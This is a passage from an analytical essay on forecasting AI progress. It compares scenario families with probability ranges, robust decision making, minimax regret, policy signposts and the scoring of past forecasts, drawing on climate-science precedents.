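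Overlap between the scenarios is a better reason not to assign probabilities. The UK office expects the real future to combine elements of several scenarios, or to move from one to another. If half of Slow Burn and half of Open Frontier come true, nobody can say which of them happened, so a probability for either has no clear meaning. The OECD's four classes are more distinct but leave gaps. For example, AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then stop, which doesn't fit any of them.

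However, this argument applies only to whole stories. A forecaster could divide the 80% horizon in 2030 into ranges that don't overlap, such as below one hour and one to ten hours, and give each a probability.

The UK scenarios leave out any intervention by the UK government so that officials can see how a policy would change each future. A probability for Transformation Economy would therefore be conditional on the government doing nothing. Forecasters can estimate such probabilities, but few people who read the number in a news report would remember the condition. Officials might also ignore a scenario with a probability of 5%, even if it would do enough damage to justify preparing for it.

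### The climate precedent

Climate scientists argued in the early 2000s about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, published 40 scenarios of future emissions without assigning them probabilities. Its next assessment used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100.

Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in *Nature* in 2001 that policymakers needed to know whether the top of the range was a serious possibility or a remote one. He argued that they would guess if the scientists who knew most about the scenarios did not tell them, and that many would treat everything in the range as equally likely.

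Outcomes are usually not equally likely even if every input is. Extreme warming, for example, requires both high emissions and a climate that reacts strongly to them. Similarly, the total of two dice can be any of the 11 numbers from 2 to 12, but a total of 12 requires two sixes, so its probability is 1 in 36, not 1 in 11.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated observations, while a society's history happens only once. Emissions depend on choices people have not yet made and on factors that influence one another. They feared that spurious expert opinion would replace an honest admission of uncertainty.

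Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper gave both sides some support that same year. In *Science*, they weighted every emission scenario equally and calculated a 90% interval of 1.7 to 4.9 degrees for warming. As Schneider had predicted, researchers had supplied the missing probabilities themselves. But the interval seemed more reliable than it was, because it depended on which scenarios the IPCC happened to write.

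The same problem arose with RCP8.5, a later scenario and the highest of four standard pathways. Many studies presented it as "business as usual", the path the world would follow without new climate policies. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this was misleading, because the scenario required coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century. Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues replied that RCP8.5 was useful for planning to mid-century, because it matched total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 to within 1%.

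Both claims can be true, since a close match over 15 years doesn't show that coal use will multiply over the next 80. Forecasters face the same difficulty with time horizon curves that match each other over past data. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC declined to assign probabilities to scenarios in general, but it described the likelihood of very high emission scenarios as low. These included RCP8.5, which researchers had treated for years as the expected outcome.

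Readers could make a similar mistake with the AI scenario families by treating "Progress Continues" as the default, both because of its name and because it is a middle option in both official sets. Continued progress may need enormous new investment and several technical breakthroughs, so it is not obviously a more natural default than a slowdown.

### What "plausible" commits an author to

The Government Office for Science distinguishes between possible, plausible and probable futures. An author who calls a scenario plausible claims at least that its parts fit together and that the evidence doesn't rule it out. Hobbs and colleagues claim little more than this when they say the evidence is "insufficient to discount" any of their scenarios. Scenarios with probabilities of 2% and 40% could both meet that standard.

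The word "plausible" must still imply some minimum probability, because nobody would use it for a one-in-a-billion future. That minimum affects which scenarios a family includes. Suppose two teams agree that a complete stall in AI progress has a probability of 5%. If one sets its minimum at 1% and the other at 10%, only the first will include a stall. The teams will then look as if they disagree about AI, when they only define "plausible" differently.

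A reader who learns only that every OECD scenario is plausible will miss important differences between them. For the stalling class, Hobbs and colleagues list evidence on both sides. Against a stall, they say that some new algorithms will probably advance AI by 2030, and that further scaling will probably bring at least small improvements. Taken at face value, these statements make a complete stall unlikely. It may still deserve a place in the scenario family, because governments that rely on rapid progress would be badly prepared for it. At the other extreme, the paper describes superintelligence as a speculative variant but also counts it as plausible.

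Authors could make the claim more informative by saying what would lead them to drop a scenario. For a stall, they might name a time horizon that would rule it out if AI systems reached it by a certain date. The OECD's figures unintentionally provide such a test. The stalling class has a 50% horizon of about four hours in 2030, and METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was three times that in the month the paper came out. Progress could still plateau at a higher level, so the stall scenario needs a new horizon figure.

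### Readers choose weights anyway

An organisation with a limited budget can't prepare equally for every future. When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the Government Office for Science's scenarios, it kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off and dropped the two in which progress slows. The department assumed high capability because it considered how the health system would use advanced AI a more important question than whether such AI would exist.

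That exercise gave the slower futures zero weight. This makes sense for finding out where rapid change would strain the health service. But it can't show what would happen if hospitals planned around advanced AI that never arrived, which is one of the main dangers a scenario family should help people notice.

As with models, equal weights depend on what the authors happened to include, even though they look neutral. Weighting the five UK scenarios equally gives Take-Off a probability of 20%, while weighting the three trajectories equally gives it 33%. Equal weights for the OECD's classes give acceleration 25%.

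Detail also affects the weights. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although its event was a special case of the first. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine. Plausible details can likewise make a well-written AI scenario more convincing, even though each one makes the scenario less likely to come true.

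### When every scenario has the same premise

A family of contrasting scenarios can look comprehensive while leaving the premises they all share untested. In both of the UK's slower scenarios, progress slows only after 2028, because of limits on computing power, data and current methods in one and a geopolitical conflict that disrupts the supply of chips in the other. Neither scenario helps an official whose plans would fail if progress slowed in 2027.

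The UK scenarios also all assume that neither regulation nor public opposition prevents AI from developing and spreading as described. The Government Office for Science deliberately excluded the UK government's policies. A decision by the United States or China to limit the development of advanced AI would matter more, but none of the five futures includes one. In Take-Off, the US government restricts who can use the best systems, but development continues rapidly. CFG's method does include a binding agreement among at least 20 countries to restrict advanced AI, so using both scenario families would partly fill this gap.

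As a third premise, the office generally assumes that more capable AI will spread more widely, because people will trust it more and find more uses for it. It acknowledges that very capable AI could spread slowly if laws, habits or high costs got in the way, which would also mean fewer job losses. None of the scenarios in the family covers that future, which would look very different to an employment ministry.

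Comparing two families reveals such premises only if their authors worked independently. The UK office and the OECD describe robots' abilities in the fastest trajectory in almost identical words, so agreement between the two families is weaker evidence than it looks, as it is between models that share inputs.

As with models that share assumptions, authors can write an extra scenario that rejects any shared premise they wouldn't bet on. For example, they might readily bet that some businesses will still use AI in 2030, but be much less willing to bet that no major government will restrict its development.

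### Attaching forecasts to scenarios

Besides its scenarios, the OECD has run a separate forecasting exercise with Hypermind, a company that collects predictions from large groups of people. This separation means that nobody has to assign a probability to a scenario, but it leaves readers to connect the results, which isn't simple. For example, the chance that AI reaches level 4 for problem solving by 2030 is not the same as the chance of the continuing class, because that class also specifies levels for eight other indicators.

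The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses the OECD's range of scenarios to describe what could happen by 2030, from a plateau to rapid acceleration. It assigns no probabilities to these scenarios, but elsewhere it reports forecasts of particular events, such as those from the pilot study on whether AI progress could soon speed up. Those forecasts are not probabilities for the OECD's accelerating class, which is defined differently.

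The report's use of the range also adds little independent support for it. Hobbs and colleagues thank members of the report's writing team for their input, and they interviewed the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, as one of their nine experts.

Another approach is to turn a scenario's milestones into forecasting questions. CFG's definitions of its nine factors are almost ready for this. One is met if a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations is publicly available, so it needs only a deadline. Another is met if AI agents could make the whole AI research process at least three times as fast. That would be much harder to judge, because agents with this ability count even if nobody uses them for research.

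The probabilities of separate milestones aren't enough to calculate the probability of a scenario that combines them. Suppose forecasters give a 50% chance to automated AI research and a 50% chance to an all-out AI race between the United States and China. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 25%. If such a race would not happen without automated research, as CFG assumes, the chance of both is 50%. Forecasters would have to estimate the probability of each combination directly, and nine yes-or-no factors have 512 combinations.

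The Forecasting Research Institute's panel question about "rapid" progress covers a whole scenario at once, but it asks panellists to predict one another's opinions.

Forecasters can also estimate how likely a milestone would be in each scenario. Suppose they agree that the milestone has a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2027 if progress continues and a 10% chance if it slows. If it happens, everyone should multiply their odds of continued progress against a slowdown by six. Someone who started with even odds moves to an 86% probability of continued progress, and someone who thought a slowdown was four times as likely moves to 60%. They still disagree, but both updated by the same factor, and neither had to publish a probability for either scenario.

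Milestones help tell scenarios apart only if their chances differ a lot between scenarios. The time horizon is a poor way to tell the OECD's continuing and accelerating classes apart in the next year or two. Under the paper's rules, the 80% horizon in October 2027 would be 4.7 hours if progress continues and 6.9 hours if it accelerates, a smaller gap than METR's historical error of a factor of two in each direction. The two paths don't differ by a factor of four until about the end of 2028. A direct measure of how much AI speeds up AI research might separate them earlier, because that speedup is one of the main expected causes of acceleration.

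## Probability ranges and decisions that need no single probability

A probability range gives a lower and an upper probability for an event, such as 20% and 60%. It is a compromise between a scenario family, which leaves readers to supply their own probabilities, and a single distribution, which can imply more knowledge than anyone has. Some decision methods need even less than a range. They compare policies across many possible futures and use probabilities only at the end, if at all.

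### How a set of distributions gives a range

A probability range usually comes from a set of probability distributions, each of which the analyst considers acceptable on the evidence. The lower probability of an event is the smallest that any distribution in the set assigns it, and the upper probability is the largest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee. Each member has a precise probability for everything and updates it by Bayes's rule, and the range shows how far the members disagree.

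Suppose four models estimate the probability of an event as 0.95, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.05, and the analyst doesn't know how to weight them. If she allows any weights, the combined probability can be anything from 0.05 to 0.95, because all the weight could go to the lowest estimate or the highest. That range accurately reflects her uncertainty about the weights, but it is so wide that it is almost useless.

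She may still be able to defend some limits. Suppose she thinks each of the first three models deserves a weight of at least 0.2, and the last deserves at most 0.2. These weights then give the lowest and highest combined probabilities:

| | Model at 0.95 | Model at 0.85 | Model at 0.40 | Model at 0.05 | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.53 |
| Highest | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.82 |

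The event is now more likely than not under every weighting she accepts. If she let the last model have a weight of up to 0.4, the lower probability would fall to 0.46 and this conclusion would no longer hold. A critic can therefore see which limit to dispute. Equal weights would have given a single probability of 0.56, without showing that the conclusion depends on the weights.

A range can be enough to settle a decision. If a precaution costs £3 million and would prevent a loss of £10 million, it pays on average whenever the event is more than 30% likely, and the whole range from 53% to 82% is above that. If the precaution costs £7 million, the event has to be more than 70% likely, and the range doesn't settle the decision because 70% falls inside it.

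Averaging can also distort what the models agree on. Suppose two experts both think that a shortage of chips and a shortage of training data are unrelated. One gives each shortage a probability of 1/3, and the other gives each 2/3. The average for each shortage is 1/2, so the probability of both would be 1/4 if they were unrelated. But the experts' probabilities that both shortages happen are 1/9 and 4/9, which average to 5/18. In the averaged forecast, the shortages are therefore connected, which neither expert believes. A set containing both experts' distributions avoids this problem.

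Probability ranges can also explain a common pattern of choices that no single probability can. Suppose an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think blue is more likely. In both cases they prefer the bet with known odds. Some economists attribute this preference to suspicion that whoever offers the bet may have arranged the urn.

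### Bayesian objections

Evidence can widen a probability range, even though it normally brings people's views closer together. The philosopher Roger White illustrates this with a coin. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that an AI company has secretly built a certain system at 20% to 80%. An employee who knows the truth takes a fair coin, paints over its markings, and writes the true answer ("yes" or "no") on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. Before the toss, the forecaster's probability of heads is 50%. The coin lands with "yes" on top. It has landed heads only if "yes" is the true answer, so her probability of heads is now 20% to 80%. The same would have happened with "no", so she knew in advance that looking at the coin would widen her range for heads.

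The reply is that no member of the committee has made a mistake. Someone who thought the system was 80% likely to exist should now think heads is 80% likely, and someone who thought it was 20% likely should now think heads is 20% likely. A group of people with precise but different views would also agree before the toss and disagree afterwards. The original 50% was precise because the coin was fair, not because the forecaster had a lot of evidence, so the width of a range is an unreliable guide to how much evidence supports it.

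The same thing could happen with AI tests. A high score is strong evidence of ability if the system had not seen the questions in training, and weak evidence if it had. A forecaster who can give only a wide probability range for whether the system had seen them may have a wider range for its ability after seeing the score than before.

A range from 0 to 100% has the opposite problem, in that ordinary evidence can't narrow it, because a probability that starts at 0% or 100% stays there. The usual answer is that nobody should start from such extreme ignorance. If the range is instead 1% to 99%, the lower end rises to 91% after evidence that is a thousand times more probable if the event happens than if it doesn't. Another proposal is to drop any distribution that gave a very low probability to what happened.

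A further objection is that ranges can leave people undecided when one option is clearly better. The philosopher Adam Elga showed this with a pair of bets, and a ministry could face a similar choice about two investments. One loses £10 million if AI progress speeds up and gains £15 million if it doesn't. For the other, the outcomes are swapped. If the chance of a speed-up is put at 20% to 80%, the average return on each investment ranges from a loss of £5 million to a gain of £10 million, so refusing either one looks reasonable. But a ministry that refuses both gives up the certain £5 million it would gain by making both.

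Elga concluded that no decision rule for probability ranges could rule out refusing both bets. Other philosophers found one that does, as he acknowledged in an erratum, but it gives odd results in other cases. The practical lesson is to judge related decisions together.

Forecasters who give ranges are also hard to hold to account. Some scoring rules for single probabilities give a forecaster the best expected score only if she reports what she really believes. Mathematicians have proved that no rule that gives one number as a score can do this for ranges. Someone who always says "5% to 95%" is hardly ever wrong, and it isn't clear how much to penalise her for vagueness. One remedy is to publish a best guess alongside the range and score that guess in the usual way.

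A weight limit of exactly 0.2 may seem just as arbitrary as an exact weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's pragmatic answer is to make the model of belief only as complicated as the problem requires. In the four-model example, the analyst can try limits of 0.1 and 0.3 and see whether the decision changes.

### Likelihood and confidence

The IPCC uses two separate scales to describe uncertainty. Its likelihood scale attaches fixed meanings to ordinary words:

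| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC's confidence scale runs from very low to very high and describes how good the basis for a statement is, judged from the evidence and how far experts agree. In 2021, for example, the IPCC said with high confidence that doubling carbon dioxide would likely warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C in the long run. It gave no probability for a sea level rise approaching two metres by 2100, but said with low confidence that such a rise could not be ruled out under very high emissions, because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets.

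Authors can often gain confidence by widening the range. In the four-model example, the analyst could have high confidence in the range from 0.05 to 0.95 as a summary of the models, medium confidence in 0.53 to 0.82, and little confidence in 0.56.

Readers often misunderstand these terms. David Budescu and colleagues tested the likelihood scale on volunteers in 24 countries and reported in 2014 that people read the words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intends. They took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than intended, and "very unlikely" a higher one. Printing the numbers next to the words reduced the problem. Readers can also forget that "likely" covers probabilities up to 100%, or take "low confidence" to mean "unlikely". American intelligence agencies have a rule against putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence.

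AI forecasters have no shared scale of this kind. Sarma and colleagues come close by rating the robustness of signals about AI timelines. They rate trends in computing power, investment and the shift towards earlier dates as high, the continuation of scaling as medium, and specific dates for AGI as low. The ratings describe how consistent and independent the signals are, so a high rating doesn't mean a signal predicts AGI accurately. A reader who sees a 50% chance of AGI by 2035 next to a low rating at least knows not to build a plan around that number.

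### What a conditional forecast adds

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event if something else happens. It can show why forecasters disagree. Suppose two forecasters agree that AGI by 2035 has a 70% chance if computing power keeps growing rapidly and a 10% chance if it doesn't. One thinks rapid growth is 80% likely and the other thinks it is 30% likely. Their overall probabilities are then 58% and 28%. The whole difference comes from their disagreement about computing power, which is much easier to monitor than progress in AI.

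Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts for a different reason. An official can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether her policy would change that chance. They would rather ask how different investments or diplomatic strategies would change the expected path of AI.

Conditional questions about policy need careful wording because the answers can reflect why a government acted as well as what its action caused. Forecasters might give a higher chance of a serious AI accident in a world where governments have imposed strict rules, because governments tend to impose such rules after alarming events. An official could wrongly conclude that the rules raise the risk. Whoever writes the question should specify that the government adopts the rules on a given date for reasons unrelated to new evidence of danger. Forecasters also can't score a conditional forecast if the condition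 never comes true.

### Robust decision making, step by step

Conventional decision analysis first settles the probabilities and then calculates the best policy. Robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, starts with the policies. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, present it as an alternative to using models to describe a single best-estimate future. An analysis typically goes through these steps, here with an invented plan to expand government testing of AI systems:

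1. **Define the decision.** The people involved list their goals, the policies open to them and the uncertainties, and choose a model that connects these. Uncertainties might include how fast the time horizon doubles and how long it takes to hire testers.
2. **Run each policy through many futures.** Analysts vary the uncertain inputs together, often in thousands of combinations, without claiming that any combination is probable.
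3. **Find where each policy fails.** An algorithm looks for a few conditions that most of the failures share. Suppose the testing plan fails in 200 of 1,000 futures. In 180 futures, the doubling time is under four months and hiring takes more than a year, and the plan fails in 150 of those.
4. **Revise the policy.** The government might train testers in advance so that hiring is faster. It also chooses signposts, which are observable events or trends that warn that the plan's assumptions are failing, and decides what to do if they appear.
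5. **Test the revised policy and repeat.** People then compare what each version gains and loses, and discuss how likely the remaining bad conditions would have to be to justify a different choice.

The two conditions in step 3 both hold in 75% of the failures, and 83% of the futures that meet both are failures. Together they define a scenario that, unlike the UK and OECD scenarios, comes from the weaknesses of a particular plan.

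RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) lists water planning, energy and coastal resilience among the areas where RAND uses the method. Analysts in these areas generally have a working model of the system. A water agency can calculate how a new reservoir would perform in a drought even if it can't say how likely the drought is.

### Choosing between three policies

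Suppose a government can prepare fully for advanced AI now, prepare in stages, or wait. The table gives invented losses for three futures, with lower numbers being better:

| Policy | Slow progress | Continued progress | Accelerated progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full preparation | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Staged preparation | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Waiting | 0 | 9 | 20 |

No policy is best in every future. One way to choose is to compare worst cases. This method favours full preparation because its loss is never more than 6. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, describes this approach as often too conservative.

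Another approach is to compare regret, the difference between a policy's loss in some future and the smallest loss possible in that future. The smallest losses are 0, 4 and 6, and subtracting them gives these regrets:

| Policy | Slow | Continued | Accelerated | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full preparation | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Staged preparation | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Waiting | 0 | 5 | 14 | 14 |

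Staged preparation has the smallest maximum regret. It is also the best policy on average for a wide range of probabilities. Let s be the probability of slow progress, and suppose the rest is split evenly between the other two futures. The expected losses are

- full preparation: 5.5 + 0.5s
- staged preparation: 6.5 − 4.5s
- waiting: 14.5 − 14.5s

Staged preparation is better than full preparation when the probability of slow progress is above 20%, and better than waiting when that probability is below 80%. An official who thinks slow progress is 30% likely and one who thinks it is 70% likely can therefore agree on staged preparation.

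The best choice also depends on the assumption that the remaining probability is split evenly between continued and accelerated progress. If all of it goes to accelerated progress, staged preparation is best only when s is between about 0.43 and 0.85. If all of it goes to continued progress, staged preparation is best whenever s is below about 0.71.

The result also depends on the losses in the table, which may be as uncertain as the probabilities. If staged preparation lost more than 12 under accelerated progress, instead of 9, its regret there would exceed 6 and full preparation would have the smallest maximum regret. The loss from preparing too much is especially hard to estimate. Sarma and colleagues point out that premature rules can favour large companies and discourage research, and nobody can count the innovations that people never pursued. If these losses are large, the 6 for full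 preparation under slow progress is too low.

Another weakness of this rule, called minimax regret, is that adding a losing policy can change which of the other policies wins. Suppose someone proposes an emergency halt to AI development, with losses of 12, 10 and 1. The smallest possible loss under accelerated progress falls from 6 to 1, so the regret of staged preparation there rises from 3 to 8. Full preparation now beats staged preparation because its maximum regret stays at 6. The halt itself has a maximum regret of 12, so nobody using the rule would choose it.

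Analysts can use regret for structural uncertainty and averages for all other uncertainty. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) does this with 100 model structures from climate economics. For each structure, it averages over the uncertain parameters to find a candidate policy. It then compares the candidates across all the structures and picks the one with the smallest maximum regret. Analysts could do the same with models of AI progress, without having to decide how probable it is that automated research makes each doubling faster than the last.

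### Signposts and RAND's triggers

Staged preparation works only if the government notices in time that progress is accelerating. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for reassessing plans that assume AGI is a long way off: AI systems show that they can complete several-week software projects on their own, or AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research.

Both triggers need sharper definitions. A system might complete one project lasting several weeks well before it can complete half of such projects. "50% of AI research" could mean half the tasks, half the working hours or half the value of the results. In its simple model of research automation, METR assumed that AI could already do between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026, so if the second trigger refers to tasks, it may have been nearly met before RAND published it.

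RAND's triggers are meant to prompt a review. Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and beaten tests that were expected to stay difficult for years, but no single achievement changed policy dramatically. People dispute what a milestone means when it is reached, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. However, a review is easy to postpone if it doesn't commit anyone to anything.

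They also recommend different kinds of evidence for different policies. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can do in tests, because a system that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat before it goes on sale. Governments can base help for workers on observed job losses, but they need to set up the retraining programmes and make room in their budgets years earlier.

A signpost has to come early enough to leave time for action. Suppose a 50% time horizon of one work-month, or 167 hours, would be dangerous, and a government needs 18 months to prepare. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the government must start preparing when it reaches 28 hours. With a doubling time of five months, it must start at 14 hours, and with three months, at 2.6 hours. The right signpost therefore depends on the growth rate, which the government doesn't know. Measurement error adds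 to the problem. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so nobody could have said with confidence whether the model's horizon had passed a signpost at 14 hours.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed warnings let harm build up unnoticed. A signpost may also become visible only when it is already time to act if companies and governments keep their most important advances secret.

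### Has anyone used these methods for AI policy?

Proposals to apply methods for deep uncertainty to AI governance are much easier to find than applications. *Rebooting AI Governance* argued for using these methods. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a 2026 project proposal, suggests building a model that could generate tens of thousands of futures for think tanks to test their plans against. Its author did not know of anyone doing this for AI governance.

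Convergence Analysis describes what may be the closest example, a paper by Hua and Belfield on how well European competition law would work in different AI futures. The paper's factors, which include the speed of AI development and the number of leading developers, allow 486 combinations. That was too many to work through by hand, so Hua and Belfield mostly examined one factor at a time. This misses effects that arise only in combination. For example, early AGI might be good if AI is easy to make safe but bad if AI is hard to make safe.

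A computer could run 486 combinations almost instantly if it had a model linking the policy to its results, but no accepted model of this kind exists for AI. The models of AI progress described earlier estimate future capabilities, not what an extra hundred government testers would achieve. An analyst would have to invent that link, and the findings could depend more on it than on the forecasts.

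Less formal versions are already in use. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, argues that many policy proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. For example, the story might depend on a regulator having information that companies don't have to provide. But a proposal that works in one story may still fail in others.

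AI companies use something like signposts in their safety policies, which call for stronger safeguards when a system reaches certain levels of capability. Mengesha objects that these triggers are internal to each company and cover each type of danger separately. He proposes a public registry in which companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file their plans for a set of scenarios in advance, including what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. They might also have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act. The registry would reveal, for example, if two organisations were each relying on the other to respond first. Participants would have to agree on which scenarios to prepare for, but not on how likely they are.

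### Choosing cases instead of probabilities

Critics can reply that choosing the cases for a robust method involves hidden judgements of probability. Suppose an analyst adds a fourth future to the table of losses, an extreme take-off in which full preparation loses 10, staged preparation 25 and waiting 60. The maximum regret of staged preparation rises to 15, and full preparation becomes the option with the smallest maximum regret. The result is the same whether the extreme future has a probability of one in three or one in a million. Including it in the table therefore has much the same effect as judging it likely enough to matter.

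Expected losses would change more gradually. Staged preparation is still best if the extreme future is less than about 9% likely and the remaining probability is split with half on slow progress and a quarter each on continued and accelerated progress. An analyst could report that 9% figure instead of arguing about whether to include the extreme future.

Many applications of robust decision making use robust satisficing instead of minimax regret. Robust satisficing favours a policy that does well enough in a wide range of futures, but its result also depends on the analyst's choices. If a loss of up to 6 is good enough, full preparation passes in all three of the original futures and staged preparation in only two. If the limit is 5, staged preparation still passes in two, but full preparation passes in only one. Counting futures has the same weakness as weighting models equally, because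 splitting slow progress into five similar cases makes it count five times.

In *Tough enough*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) ask whether this rule seems reasonable only because people tacitly assume that a policy that works in more futures is more likely to succeed. If so, the rule relies on the kind of probabilities that deep uncertainty was supposed to rule out.

Defenders of robust decision making can answer that the choice of cases is at least visible. Anyone can add a future, change a loss and run the analysis again, whereas it can be hard to see what went into an expert's 35%. Analysts can also test policies against several probability distributions, which is close to using a probability range, as in the result that staged preparation is best for any s between 0.2 and 0.8.

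For some decisions, no policy does well enough in every scenario. Convergence Analysis accepts that planners then have to judge which group of scenarios is more likely. Some institutions also need numbers from the start. An insurer, for example, has to quote a single premium, not a range such as £1 million to £19 million. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that if the public ends up paying for damage from AI, governments will need to understand how large the losses could be and how they are distributed.

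When a decision requires numbers, people disagree about how reliable they must be. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) has some sympathy for the view that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, although she is much more worried about that risk than the people who hold this view. She fears that looser standards of evidence would help cranks, such as anti-vaccine campaigners, more than they would help careful AI regulation. But she also thinks strict standards could prove fatal in the case of AI, because the technology is changing faster than scientists can establish facts about it. A policy that makes sense across a wide range of probabilities would partly avoid this conflict, since its supporters wouldn't need to prove any one estimate right.

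## How past statements of uncertainty have fared

Some forecasts of AI progress have reached their target dates, so we can compare the outcomes with the ranges that forecasters gave in advance. For forecasts that are still open, we can check whether forecasters changed their minds more than their ranges implied. Both checks need ranges, but most published results contain only medians.

### Scoring a range

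Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecaster's stated intervals. If her 90% intervals are well calibrated, they should contain about 18 outcomes in 20. If the questions are also independent, she would miss five or more only about 4% of the time, so five misses would be good evidence that her intervals were too narrow, though four could easily be bad luck.

Coverage is easy to manipulate. A forecaster could get 90% coverage without being informative by giving nine absurdly wide intervals and one absurdly narrow one. Scoring rules that reward honest reports, known as proper scores, remove this temptation. A common choice for whole distributions is the continuous ranked probability score. For every possible threshold, the analyst takes the stated probability that the outcome will exceed it, subtracts 1 if it did or 0 if it didn't, and squares the difference. The penalty is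 the sum of the squares over all thresholds.

The table does this for only four thresholds. Two invented forecasters predict a time horizon, and both have a median of 4 hours.

| | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of more than 2 hours | 95% | 75% |
| Chance of more than 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of more than 8 hours | 5% | 25% |
| Chance of more than 16 hours | 0% | 10% |
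| Penalty if the horizon is 5 hours | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Penalty if the horizon is 10 hours | 1.16 | 0.89 |

Suppose two forecasts of the horizon have the same median, but the narrow one has a 90% interval of 2 to 8 hours, while the wide one gives a one-in-four chance of more than 8. If the horizon turns out to be 10 hours, both medians are equally wrong, but only the narrow forecast has a bad range. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's median is too low half the time, so a low median alone doesn't show that a forecast was poorly calibrated.

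Questions about AI are rarely independent, so a run of misses is weaker evidence of poor calibration than it would be if they were. With 20 independent questions, all 20 medians would be too low by chance only about once in a million times. But suppose all 20 results depend on whether developers find a better way to train AI systems to reason. A forecaster with well-calibrated 90% ranges has a 10% chance of being surprised by that development, and if she is, she may miss all 20. By the earlier formula for models with correlated errors, 20 questions with a correlation of 0.5 count as only 1.9 independent ones.

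### Probabilities from 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 included short-run questions as well as its questions about catastrophes by 2100. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of its 172 questions that have answers so far. Usefully, it gives the probabilities that participants assigned to what actually happened in AI:

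| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A 90% interval leaves a 5% chance of a result above its top end. If the benchmark figures are the chances of a score at least as high as the actual one, all three benchmark results were inside the superforecasters' interval, though two were near the top. Only the Olympiad result was outside, and the domain experts' interval would have contained all four. The superforecasters therefore did much better than their medians suggest, although four surprises in the same direction still count against them. The four results are probably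 closer to one or two independent tests than to four, because two concern mathematics and all depend on progress in language models.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Their low AI forecasts therefore don't seem to come from a general habit of expecting technology to improve slowly.

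Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such algorithms. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat trend extrapolation. Accuracy on these questions barely correlated with forecasters' estimates of existential risk, so the results don't help much in choosing between the long-run views.

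### A panel overtaken within weeks

The institute's monthly panel made some forecasts much closer to the target date, and they were still too low. In November and December 2025, the panel predicted the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one of the benchmark's problem sets.

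A reader pointed out that the set had 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. A system that solves 14% of such problems on average would get at least five right about once in 20 attempts. The question was also about the highest score by any system, which favours lucky results. A panellist could therefore have judged AI's ability correctly and still given too low a number. The 14% was probably still too low, but the 19-point gap overstates the error.

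The institute's summary gives no range for the 2026 forecast, so we can't tell from it whether the typical expert's interval was too narrow. Panellists did disagree, since a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

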